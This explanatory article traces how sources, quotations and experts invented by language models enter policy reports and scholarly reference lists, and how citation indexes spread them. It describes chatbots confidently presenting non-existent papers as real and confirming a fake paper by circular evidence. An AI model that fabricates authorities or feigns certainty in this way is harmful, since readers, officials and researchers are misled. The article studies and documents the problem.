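# How authorities invented by language models spread through policy and security writing

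## What a fabricated authority is and how it travels

Language models write text by predicting which words are likely to come next, and they sometimes cite papers, court rulings and experts that do not exist. People have presented these citations as real in news stories, court filings and government reports.

In February 2025 the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø, short of money and planning to close schools, put a background report out for public consultation. Its reference list included *Kvalitet i skolen* ("Quality in School"), a 2018 book attributed to the education researcher Thomas Nordahl and others. Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025) reports that Nordahl never wrote it. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), a review the municipality later commissioned, traces the mistake to a late stage of the work, when staff had ChatGPT summarise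 an existing text about school size and then asked it for sources. The review lists seven works that ChatGPT made up in reply. Staff at the University of Tromsø found the errors in March, when they checked the references before responding to the consultation, and the municipality withdrew the proposal.

PwC concluded that the invented works had not affected the proposal, because the municipal council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. That seems plausible, since the sources were added last, to support a text that had already been written.

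A fabricated authority is an invented source, person, ruling or quotation that someone offers in support of a claim. Hallucination is a broader term for any plausible but false output that a language model presents as fact. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, uses the term for made-up cases and quotes as well as factual errors. A model that gets a date wrong has hallucinated, but it has fabricated an authority only if it also cites a non-existent source for the date.

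### Five errors that reports often merge

A non-existent reference, also called a ghost, phantom or hallucinated citation, is a citation to a work that nobody wrote, such as the Nordahl book. Some writers also call it a zombie citation, but the librarian Aaron Tay, in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, keeps that term for real papers that journals have retracted. Part of the reference is often genuine. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), for example, mentions real authors' names attached to fictitious titles. A reader can expose a non-existent reference by searching for the title in several catalogues and then asking the supposed author. iTromsø, the local newspaper that broke the Tromsø story, did both. Its account of the investigation, *Skolen min* (2026), describes searches of the web, university repositories, a library system and Norway's national register of research,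 followed by phone calls to the researchers. An empty search result is strong evidence but not quite proof, because catalogues have gaps. For that reason *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing education, called a reference hallucinated only when repeated manual searches had failed and some of its details were verifiably false.

Citing a real work with the wrong author, year, journal or identifier is a different fault from inventing the work. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to supply missing references for passages from biomedical papers. One model returned the exact title of a published study of cardiovascular fat tissue with an identifier that led to a paper on orthodontics. More often the model gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors. Even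 where the title and an identifier both matched a real paper, only 51.7% of the author lists were right. Readers can check for these errors by following the identifier and comparing the record with the reference field by field.

Researchers disagree about whether a wrong detail makes a reference "hallucinated". Tay says that a slightly wrong year does not make a ghost reference, because such errors usually come from defects in a database. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), however, counts a changed publication year as hallucinated. The formal definition in *CiteAudit* (2026) also covers a wrong year, since it treats a citation as hallucinated if no authoritative record matches all its essential fields: title, authors, identifier, venue and year. The choice of definition greatly affects the reported hallucination rate. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025)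 checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 by hand and found that 15 were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, and 17 matched nothing. The model hallucinated 17% of its references under the narrow definition and 85% under the broad one.

An unfaithful citation names a real work, with correct details, that does not support the claim attached to it. In May 2025, the technology site Techdirt published *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025), whose headline also accused the US government report on children's health of misinterpreting other studies. A catalogue search won't catch this kind of error because the cited work exists, so somebody has to read the work and compare it with the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) treats detecting invented references and checking real ones against their context as separate lines of research. Software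 for checking real references exists, but Tay considers none of it foolproof.

An invented quotation attributes words to a real person who never said them or a real document that doesn't contain them. iTromsø's reporters phoned researchers cited in the school report and learned that it contained false quotations as well as false references. To check a quotation, a reader can search the original text or recording for the words, or ask the speaker if neither can be found. Confirming that the person or book exists doesn't show that the quotation is real.

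An invented person is an expert or official who does not exist. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that the site News-USA Today had quoted five people as EFF staff members in two months, including a "Sarah Chen" and a "Javier Morales". The EFF employs none of them, and Richman reports that they do not exist. Checking a staff directory or calling the organisation would have shown that they did not work there.

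### Why a model can invent a source so easily

Developers train a language model on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is. The software picks one of the likely ones, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. None of these steps involves looking anything up. The model's only information about a particular paper is whatever traces training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The judges' guidance concludes that such output is the most likely combination of words and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

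References suit this process well because they all look alike. The training text constantly repeats the pattern of a few surnames, a year in brackets, a title with a colon in it, a journal, a volume and a page range, but it may contain the details of any one obscure paper only a handful of times or never. Niimi gives an example from marketing. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors and a page range. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the name of the journal seem to come from different real publications, and the model filled in the rest.

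If that account is right, models should cite famous papers more accurately, and in Niimi's sample they did. The accuracy of a reference rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,200 citations GPT-4.1 reproduced the details almost word for word. The sample is small and covers one model and one discipline. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) examined 108,000 references from nine fairly small open models. Author names were wrong far more often than any other part of the reference. When a prompt asked for fifteen references at once, every model got fewer than 14% of the author fields right. Changing the requested citation style made no measurable difference across the eight styles tested, so readers can't tell from a reference's polish whether the model had the facts.

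Chen and colleagues write that a model working from memory cannot distinguish confident recall from confident fabrication. Their experiments qualify this somewhat, because simple classifiers trained on one model's internal activity could separate correct details from false ones, scoring between 0.81 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. The internal activity therefore contains some trace of the difference, but this does not stop the model from writing the false reference.

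A job title is at least as easy to imitate as a citation. News stories introduce someone by name, post and organisation, then give their opinion in a sentence or two. A model can invent all of these details as readily as a volume number. An expert also has no identifier that a reader could look up.

When models fabricate references, they seem to invent new ones rather than repeat old fakes. Topaz and colleagues included 50 passages that had carried a fabricated reference in print, to see whether the same context would bring the same reference back, and it almost never did. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the responses were fabricated, and for the five models first released in 2026 the share was 35.3%. Models rarely said that they could not supply a source, partly because training tends to reward a confident guess. The main exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52.1% of the time and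 had the lowest fabrication rate, at 10.2%.

All these models were answering from memory. With retrieval, a system first searches a collection of documents, and the model answers from what the search finds. Tay describes a further safeguard that academic search tools can add. The system gives each retrieved paper a label, such as R1, and the model writes only the label. Ordinary code then checks the labels against the list of retrieved papers and prints the full reference, so the model never composes one. Tay informally tested 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. His checking service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with defective records.

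The protection is limited because code can confirm that a paper was among the search results, but the model may still misreport what the paper says. Any false records in the collection will also appear in the results. A chatbot that searches the open web is more likely to pick up false references, because web pages repeat them.

### The route from invention to accepted source

An invention that ends up as an accepted source passes through five steps.

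1. The model invents. In Tromsø the request almost asked for it: the text was finished and needed references.
2. An author adopts the invention. Members of the Tromsø working group each answered for the quality of their own text. Someone did leave a comment in the draft asking whether AI had generated the sources, but PwC found that no single person was responsible for following it up.
3. A publisher or agency issues it. Tromsø's senior managers received the report on a Friday, and staff presented it to the heads of the municipality's units on the Monday. PwC judged such a reading too general to catch errors in a reference list. From here on the invention has an institution's name on it.
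4. Others copy or index it. Authors lift references from one another's lists, and some search indexes build a citation-only record, an entry that rests on other papers' reference lists and not on the work itself. Google Scholar does this.
5. People or models later find the copies and take them as evidence that the original exists. This is circular confirmation, in which a repetition of a claim passes for independent support.

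The Tromsø references reached the third step before the university's staff looked them up. Other official documents have reached the same step. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, groups the American health report with reports from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and a draft AI policy in South Africa, which all appeared within a year of one another.

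Many readers accept a reference without checking it because a citation is supposed to mean that someone has already consulted the source, but often nobody has. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of those who cite a paper have read it. Peer reviewers focus on method and argument, and copy editors on format. Some journals run automated checks, but these mostly test whether an identifier works, so a reference to a non-existent paper gets through if it has no identifier. Readers of an official report have even less reason to check, since they assume the agency did.

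George, who teaches international relations at Stanford, points out that models fabricate more on specialised subjects than on familiar ones, which fits Niimi's finding about citation counts. Fewer readers can spot a fake on those subjects. She thinks the danger is greatest in security work, because officials may act on a threat assessment before anyone rereads its footnotes, whereas an appeals court can undo a ruling that rests on invented cases. She is warning about what could happen, as she knows of no public case in which AI-generated citations undermined a nuclear assessment.

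### Why a false citation does not prove AI use

People produced non-existent references long before chatbots did, by misremembering a paper, merging two papers into one or copying someone else's typing error. Tay examined one such reference and found that some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, although he adds that the journals were poor enough to make those dates doubtful. Fraud leaves similar traces, and *How Are Citations Wrong?* mentions "sneaked references", which people use to manipulate citation counts.

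It can be hard to tell whether a language model invented a source. A report on education in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited a 2008 film, *Schoolyard Games*, that the National Film Board says does not exist. The same citation reportedly appears in a University of Victoria style guide, which warns students that many of its examples are fictitious, according to *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources*. A chatbot or a person could have copied it from there. Aaron Tucker, who studies the history of AI in Canada, could not find many of the report's other sources. He called fabricated sources a telltale sign of AI but said of this case, "Whether that's AI, I don't know", as quoted in TechSpot's *Education report promoting AI ethics under fire for fake sources*.

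Traces left by the software are better evidence. According to George, the *Washington Post* found dozens of footnotes in the American health report that still carried a marker from OpenAI's citation system. Detection programs provide weaker evidence. iTromsø ran the school report through ZeroGPT, which handles Norwegian badly. It attributed 9 of the report's 18 references to AI, but little of the text. The newspaper then built its own detector, and decided it could tell readers only that passages resembled AI output. By then the municipality had admitted using AI. After months of appeals, the newspaper obtained several hundred pages of chat logs that showed how. In them, the project leader instructs ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources.

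## A paper on education governance that nobody wrote

Ben Williamson researches education and data at the University of Edinburgh and edits an academic journal. In December 2025 an author sent the journal a manuscript that cited him for a paper he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". (Datafication means turning an activity, such as schooling, into data.) The reference placed the paper in the *European Educational Research Journal* for 2021, volume 20, issue 3, pages 279 to 296. Williamson had published in that journal and works on all the subjects in the title.

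Williamson (2026) told the story on his blog, Code Acts in Education, on 30 January 2026, in a post titled *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*. He describes searching the web for the paper's title and finding a second version. This one listed Nelli Piattoeva as co-author and gave a different journal and year (*Education and Information Technologies*, 2022, volume 27, pages 3515 to 3531). Williamson has written with Piattoeva, but never for that journal. He then tried Google Scholar. Tay, who heard of the case through a Bluesky post, reports that Google Scholar listed the paper with 43 citations.

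Anyone could have disproved either version by looking up the pages in the journal volume. The title had already appeared in dozens of other publications when the manuscript's author happened to send the reference to one of the two people certain to recognise it as false.

### How a missing paper gets a record

A citation index is a database of which works cite which. Tay describes four stages in building one. The index first collects works such as journal articles, conference papers and book chapters. Software then extracts the reference list from each work. Next, it tries to match each reference to a work already in the index. Finally, it totals the matches to give the citation count shown beside a paper.

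Matching is the hard part, because authors abbreviate journal names, leave out initials and make typing errors. Google does not publish Scholar's rules, but Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, describe a checking program of their own that does a similar job. It splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue, looks for the title in several databases, and measures how far the title it finds differs from the one in the reference. The measure is the Levenshtein distance: the number of single characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. A common way to convert this number into a score is:

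similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer title)

Xu and colleagues' program counts two titles as the same if their similarity is above 0.9. "Education governance and datafication" has 37 characters, including spaces. "Educational governance and datafication" adds two characters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/39, or about 0.95, and the program would accept the match. "Education governance and data" drops eight characters from the first title, so the similarity is 1 − 8/37, or about 0.78, and the program would reject it.

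They chose 0.9 because it separates real references from many generated ones. Only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or lower, mostly because of scanning errors and typos, compared with 50.3% of the references that language models had produced. The other half of the models' references had titles close to those of real works, and comparing titles alone would not show whether their authors or journals were wrong.

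A very strict rule for matching references to papers misses real citations, while a loose one credits references to the wrong papers. Loose matching seems to have affected Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who studies fabricated papers. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that Google Scholar notified him of a new citation in the *International Dental Journal*. He did not recognise the reference, although its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. When an index matches references this way, an invented reference adds to a real paper's citation count and gets no record of its own.

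When a reference matches nothing in its index, Google Scholar often creates a citation-only record instead of leaving the reference out of the search results. It puts the label "CITATION" in front of the title and usually gives no link to a text. The record has no abstract, because Google Scholar has never had the document, and its author and date come from the citing papers. It still has a citation count, which rises whenever Google Scholar matches another reference to it.

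These records have a legitimate use. Many real works exist only in print or on sites that Google Scholar does not cover, and without these records, citations to them would not appear in the index. Tay's own blog posts have citation-only records for this reason. A wrong initial in an author's name can also prevent a match and produce a separate record. Tay guesses that Google Scholar creates a record only after several works have cited the same thing.

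As far as Tay can tell, two other large indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, display only the references they can match to a work they hold and create no citation-only records for the rest. Until a recent overhaul, OpenAlex admitted only works it could find in Crossref, a registry where publishers record their articles' identifiers. Many AI tools for academic search draw on these two indexes, and some follow citations from paper to paper. If that's right, these tools can't reach a citation-only record there, though they can still follow a false link created by loose matching. Scopus and Web of Science, the main commercial indexes, keep unmatched references, but in separate search functions that few people use.

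Someone searching Google Scholar can easily mistake a citation-only record for a paper that is merely hard to get. Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, call this a gap between being discoverable and being authentic. They examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers on AI in education and related subjects, published from 2023 to 2025, and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. Some of those references may be incomplete descriptions of real works. But researchers who looked up an invented one could find it in a search engine because other papers had cited it.

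False records also appear outside Google Scholar. Many journal platforms link each reference to the catalogue of the reader's library. Tay points out that the software behind these links builds a catalogue page from the details in the reference, whether or not the work exists. The page looks like any other and may include an option to order a copy from another library.

### Asking a chatbot whether the paper exists

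Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran the GPT-5.2 Instant model and could search the web, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. ChatGPT replied confidently that the paper existed. Its source was a page from another journal, which had published an article citing the non-existent paper.

This confirmation is circular, because the page showed only that somebody had cited the paper, which Tay already knew. A citation is good evidence that a work exists only if people would be unlikely to cite the work if it didn't exist. That may be a fair assumption for an obscure print-only book, but not for a title that chatbots keep producing, because pages citing the title will accumulate even though there is no paper.

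A real paper leaves other traces, such as a page on the publisher's site, an entry in the journal's table of contents and an identifier that leads to the article. Librarians look for these and become suspicious when a supposed journal article appears only in reference lists. Tay wonders whether a model with access to databases such as Crossref and PubMed could learn to check references in the same way.

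The paid version of ChatGPT, which spent longer reasoning, did better. It sometimes concluded that the paper was fake, but it gave the opposite answer when the question was worded differently. When it was right, it had found the original Bluesky post in which the supposed authors disowned the paper. Most invented references have no such post, so this success is weak evidence of how the same model would handle an ordinary fake. Tay's test was also informal, covered one reference, and used models that are now about a year old.

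Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot usually can't read a citation-only record directly. But it can read articles by people who trusted the record, and the library pages and reference managers that reproduce its details. Tay therefore expects the problem to continue even if models stop inventing references and cite only what they find on the web.

### Thirty versions of one reference

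Tay was reluctant to blame chatbots for the original error because some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021. A reader who replied to Tay's article checked the citing works one by one and traced 41 of the 44 that Google Scholar then listed. The earliest was dated 31 December 2023, and nearly all came from 2025. The article dated 2021 was almost certainly given the wrong year, since the journal's own data show it was submitted in 2025. The 2019 citation seems to have been to a different work by one of the two authors.

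The reader also found at least 30 different versions of the reference in the citing works, naming more than a dozen journals and academic presses. Nine cited Routledge books that do not exist, with varying subtitles and years. Four cited entries in the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Education*, each with a different invented identifier. Only three references were identical, and all three cited the article in *Education and Information Technologies*.

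People who copy a reference from one another normally keep the journal and the year, apart from the occasional typing error. Thirty versions are much easier to explain if language models invented the reference repeatedly for different users and Google Scholar then grouped the results under one title. On this reading, the high count of 43 citations came mostly from that grouping and less from copying. The reply is only a comment under a blog post, but it is detailed and anyone can check it, whereas Tay himself doubted the dates his argument depended on.

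*How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a later study of this one reference featured on Digital Humanities Now, concludes that invented references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. "Education governance and datafication" is little more than a list of keywords, and Williamson and Piattoeva have both written on the subject. A model that picks likely words could easily produce the same title and names in separate conversations, but the volume and page numbers would vary because nothing in the request determines them.

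The study used 137 source papers from Google Scholar and ordinary Google searches, and found duplicate references in nearly 30% of cases. That allows for more copying than the reader's tally does, but identical references don't prove copying. The study's author also had AI write ten essays on datafication and school governance. The AI hallucinated 9.2% of the references in these essays, and one reference exactly matched the most common version of the false paper. The model may have made up that reference itself or picked it up from the web.

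Topaz and colleagues found the opposite in biomedicine, where models almost never repeated a particular fake reference. The prompts may explain the difference, since a broad request for work on datafication and school governance practically supplies the title. Models may also have learned the false reference from their training text. Tay thinks this is unlikely, because any one error makes up a tiny share of that text, but he knows of no study that has tested it.

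Williamson's exposure of the paper got wide attention. University of Edinburgh's *AI is Inventing Academic Articles* (2026) reports that he discussed the "phantom article" with *The Observer* in March, and he later gave interviews to *Inside Higher Ed* and to a science magazine for children. The publicity makes anyone who searches for the title more likely to find a warning, but it does not remove the reference from the papers that cite it. Even when an author removes the reference, the citation count may not fall. According to the reader who replied to Tay, one paper's authors deleted the false citation while revising their preprint, but Google Scholar did not index the paper again and kept counting the citation.

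### How much authors copied before chatbots

People had already spread a citation to a non-existent paper without help from AI. Retraction Watch's *The “phantom reference”* (2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, an emeritus professor of statistics at Leiden University, went looking for an article called "The art of writing a scientific article". Neither the article nor its supposed journal, the *Journal of Science Communications*, existed, yet Web of Science showed almost 400 citations. The publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own.

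Newspapers in Britain, the Netherlands and Austria covered the discovery. Harzing (2019) reports in *The phantom reference strikes again* that two years later the count had passed 500. The Elsevier reference is a much clearer case of copying than Williamson's, because the original is known and had complete details to copy.

In *Read Before You Cite!* (2003), the best-known attempt to measure such copying, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury studied misprints in citations. If two papers give the same wrong page number for a source, one author probably copied the reference from the other, or both copied it from a third paper. Of about 4,300 citations to one famous physics paper, 196 contained a misprint. Those 196 citations contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

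Simkin and Roychowdhury reasoned that 45 authors had each introduced a new misprint and that the other 151 had copied an existing one. They gave the 45 the benefit of the doubt by assuming they had read the paper. The proportion of readers is then 45/196, or about 23%, which is the basis for the estimate of roughly 20%. Nair, in an article for the publishing-services company Enago, gives their estimate as the share of citations that authors copy from other papers' reference lists, some 70 to 90%.

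The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Identical misprints come from copying. This is reasonable for an odd page number and less so for a slip that many people would make.
- Anyone who copied the reference had not read the paper. This is the weakest assumption, since a researcher can read a paper carefully and still paste the reference from somewhere else. It makes the estimate of readers too low.
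- Anyone who introduced a new misprint had read the paper. Some of them may have copied a correct reference and mistyped it, which would make the estimate too high.
- Authors whose references contain misprints read as much as everyone else does. If they are more careless than average, the estimate is again too low.

The method is therefore better evidence of how often authors copy references than of how often they read the works cited. A more recent survey by Xu and colleagues has a similar limit. Of the authors who answered, 41.5% admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them. That habit is enough to spread a false reference, but those authors may still have read the works they cited. Among the reviewers in the survey, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly.

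### How a few early citations come to dominate

Copying citations favours works that already have them, because those works appear in more of the reference lists that people copy from. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a new field has 100 real works, all equally worth citing, and one paper that does not exist. By chance, three of the first ten citations go to the non-existent paper and one each to seven of the real works.

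From then on, 20% of citations come from authors who read and choose evenly among the 100 real works. The other 80% come from authors who copy an existing citation at random. Readers never cite the non-existent paper because it has no text to read, so every further citation it receives is a copy.

Eight of the next ten citations will be copies. The non-existent paper has three of the first ten citations, so on average it will receive three tenths of those eight copies, or 2.4. This raises its count by 80%, from 3 to 5.4, and the count rises by another 80% each time the total number of citations doubles. The table shows average results and assumes that authors in each round copy only from earlier rounds.

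| Total citations in the field | Non-existent paper | Real work with one early citation | Real work with no early citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| 160 | 31.5 | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| 640 | 102.0 | 37.0 | 3.0 |

By the end, the non-existent paper has 102 citations, compared with three for a typical real work that started with none. It and the seven real works with an early citation hold 56% of all citations, although the 93 others are just as good. If half of authors read works before citing them, the non-existent paper would finish with about 34 citations, and if all of them did, it would stay at three.

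The example leaves out new inventions by models. In Williamson's case, models apparently kept generating new versions of the reference, which would add to the count even if nobody copied anything.

Copying can also give undeserved authority to a claim whose sources all exist. The neurologist Steven Greenberg showed this in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, which the BMJ published in 2009. He studied a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. Some papers claimed that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg mapped how papers on the subject cited one another and found 242 papers with 675 citations that dealt with the belief.

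Those citations formed 220,553 supporting paths, where a path is a chain of papers, each citing the next. The number is so large because paths multiply with each layer of citations. Suppose a paper cites three reviews, each of those cites the same three older reviews, and each older review cites the same three experiments. Those 21 citations create 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 paths from the first paper to the experiments. Another layer of three reviews would add nine citations and triple the paths to 81, without any new experiment.

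Greenberg identified three ways in which the belief had gained more authority than the data justified. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened or contradicted it. Papers with no data of their own, such as reviews, greatly increased the number of citations in its favour. Some authors presented a hypothesis as fact when they cited it. Greenberg also used a freedom of information request to obtain grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded. He found the same distortions in them, sometimes as part of the argument for funding.

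## An audit of 111 million references

Few invented references reach someone certain to recognise them, as Williamson's did, so counting them requires checking reference lists in bulk. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest audit so far, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. They estimate that 2025 papers in four collections contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

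Three of the collections hold preprints or working papers, which authors post without waiting for peer review. PubMed Central holds articles from peer-reviewed journals.

| Collection | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
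| SSRN | Social science, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These are shares of references, so arXiv's 0.39% means about one reference in 256. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but PubMed Central is so much larger that it accounts for nearly two thirds of the month's total. Zhao and colleagues checked only a tenth of PubMed Central's recent papers and evidently scaled up the count.

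### How the matching worked

Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe their matching rules in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They set aside references without titles, then compared each remaining title with the combined records of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. They counted two titles as a match if at most three single-character edits separated them, if the longer one began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than a tenth of their combined length. These steps dealt with 95.1% of the references.

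Many of the unmatched references were news stories or other items that a scholarly index would not include. In others, the software had extracted the journal's name instead of the title. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to remove the non-academic items and extract the titles again. After another search, 1.54% of references still had no match, so they looked for those in Google Scholar.

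Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar had a citation-only record for it with at least three citations. The invented paper "Education governance and datafication" has 43 citations, so it counts as real under that rule. Zhao and colleagues chose lenient rules because they preferred undercounting inventions to overcounting them, but this rule misses the inventions that have spread furthest.

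### Why the estimate cannot identify a fake

Some references had no match long before ChatGPT, because the work was obscure, the author had translated its title or the software had garbled the text. The unmatched share held fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that level as a baseline of ordinary failures and attribute the later excess to language models:

excess = unmatched share this month − unmatched share in November 2022

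estimated inventions = excess × number of references this month

They make the comparison within journals and other venues, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals does not look like a rise in invented references.

Suppose 0.30% of a collection's references had no match before ChatGPT and 0.69% have none now. Out of 100,000 references, 690 are now unmatched. About 300 of those are ordinary failures, which leaves an estimated 390 inventions, or 0.39%. The software cannot tell the two groups apart because it records only that each search failed. Any one of the 690 has a 57% chance (390/690) of being invented, and anyone who called them all invented would be wrong about 300 times. When the excess was only 0.05%, the chance would have been 14%. The total of 390 can still be quite accurate, much as a health service can estimate a winter's excess deaths without knowing which patients would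 have lived.

The method depends on ordinary matching failures staying at their 2022 level. If authors have since cited more works that the databases are slow to add, some of the excess unmatched references are real. As a check, eight students searched the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share they judged non-existent roughly agreed with the calculation, although a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

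The figure of 146,932 is also less exact than it looks, because the data end in August 2025 and Zhao and colleagues projected the rest of the year from a fitted growth curve. The method is only precise enough to support "about 150,000".

The evidence that language models are to blame is good but indirect. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). The steepest rise began in mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The time journals take to publish could explain such a delay in biomedicine, but not on arXiv, where papers appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search tools and research assistants, which came later than plain chatbots, began producing citations automatically.

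### Who cites the inventions and who gets the credit

The distribution suggests that the increase came from many authors, not from a few people mass-producing worthless papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Most of the contamination is therefore in papers whose other references are fine, which is consistent with authors accepting a batch of suggestions from a chatbot and checking only some of them.

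Zhao and colleagues compared the last-named authors on affected papers with those on unaffected papers from the same month and field. Before 2023, those on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up. Newcomers know the literature less well and are less likely to notice an invented title, and AI may also have helped them write more. Larger teams had lower rates of invented references, perhaps because more people looked at the list.

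Many of the names in invented references on arXiv match no researcher. Those that do match mostly credit researchers who are already prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those cited in comparable real references. The matching names are also somewhat more often men's. A model that picks likely names would favour the ones that appear most often in its training data. The genuine references in the same papers also lean towards prominent authors. Because genuine references far outnumber invented ones, a model's real recommendations may shift more credit than its inventions do.

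### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission belongs on the site. They often look only at the title and abstract, though software also alerts them to oddities such as an unusual bibliography. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. So moderators do turn away a disproportionate number of bad reference lists, mostly for other reasons. But arXiv accepts the great majority of submissions, and an estimated 78.8% of the invented references got through.

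Zhao and colleagues found the published journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review.

That figure excludes preprints that journals rejected. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that in January 2026 she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions because of fake references. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a checking tool, told them that the tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. He has a commercial interest, but his observation is compatible with the 85.3%, because journals may reject many of these papers and still rarely correct the reference lists of the ones they accept.

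A journal's standing offers little protection against invented references. In PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues found markedly lower rates in the most-cited tenth of journals and markedly higher rates in the least-cited tenth, but no clear trend among the journals in between.

### Why the SSRN rate matters for policy

On SSRN, 1.91% of references are to works that do not exist, which is about one in a list of 50 on average. These invented references are also more concentrated in particular papers than on arXiv, since the share of SSRN papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by two percentage points.

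Economists and legal scholars post working papers on SSRN well before a journal publishes them. Policy writers draw on these papers for recent questions, when little else is available. The rate suggests that the newest research on such questions has some of the least reliable reference lists, so a policy writer who copies a citation from one of them may be citing a work that doesn't exist.

SSRN also hosts papers from other fields, including medicine, through partnerships with journals, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with only social science papers and found the same rise. They do not report a separate rate for law. They also did not check citations of court rulings or government reports, because their software excluded anything that was not an academic work. Only 57% of SSRN manuscripts had reference data to check. The 1.91% rate covers academic references in working papers,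 and journals in economics or law may have a lower rate.

### The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, whose group also tested the 26 models, took up the subject after a mistake of his own. He told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that a chatbot had added an invented reference while polishing his commentary. He had checked the references, but the journal's editor queried the invented one.

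His team's audit, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026, covers about 2.5 million PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The audit starts from identifiers, whereas Zhao and colleagues started from titles. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had a PubMed identifier. Software compared each of these references with the record its identifier led to. If the two disagreed and no database held the cited title, the team classed the reference as fabricated. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers.

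News reports give two sets of rates, one for papers containing fabricated references and one for the references themselves. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 among papers published in early 2026. That last rate is about 36 per 10,000, but CIDRAP also gives a rise from 4 to 56.9 "per 10,000 papers". The higher figure counts fabricated references, as 林 makes clear, and one paper can contain several. Dividing 56.9 by 36.1 gives about 1.6 fabricated references per affected paper, close to the average of 1.4 for the whole audit. The widely quoted twelvefold increase is also in references, while the share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

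Review articles had a rate 57% above that of other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000), and here too it is unclear what is being counted. The figures almost certainly count affected papers, not fabricated references. Most papers are not reviews, so the overall average should fall between the two rates and close to the lower one. The audit's overall figure of 11.4 affected papers per 10,000 fits that pattern, while its figure of 16.4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is close to the higher rate. Reviews cite more works than other articles do, so they would be affected more often even if each reference were no more likely to be false. The result still matters for patients because clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

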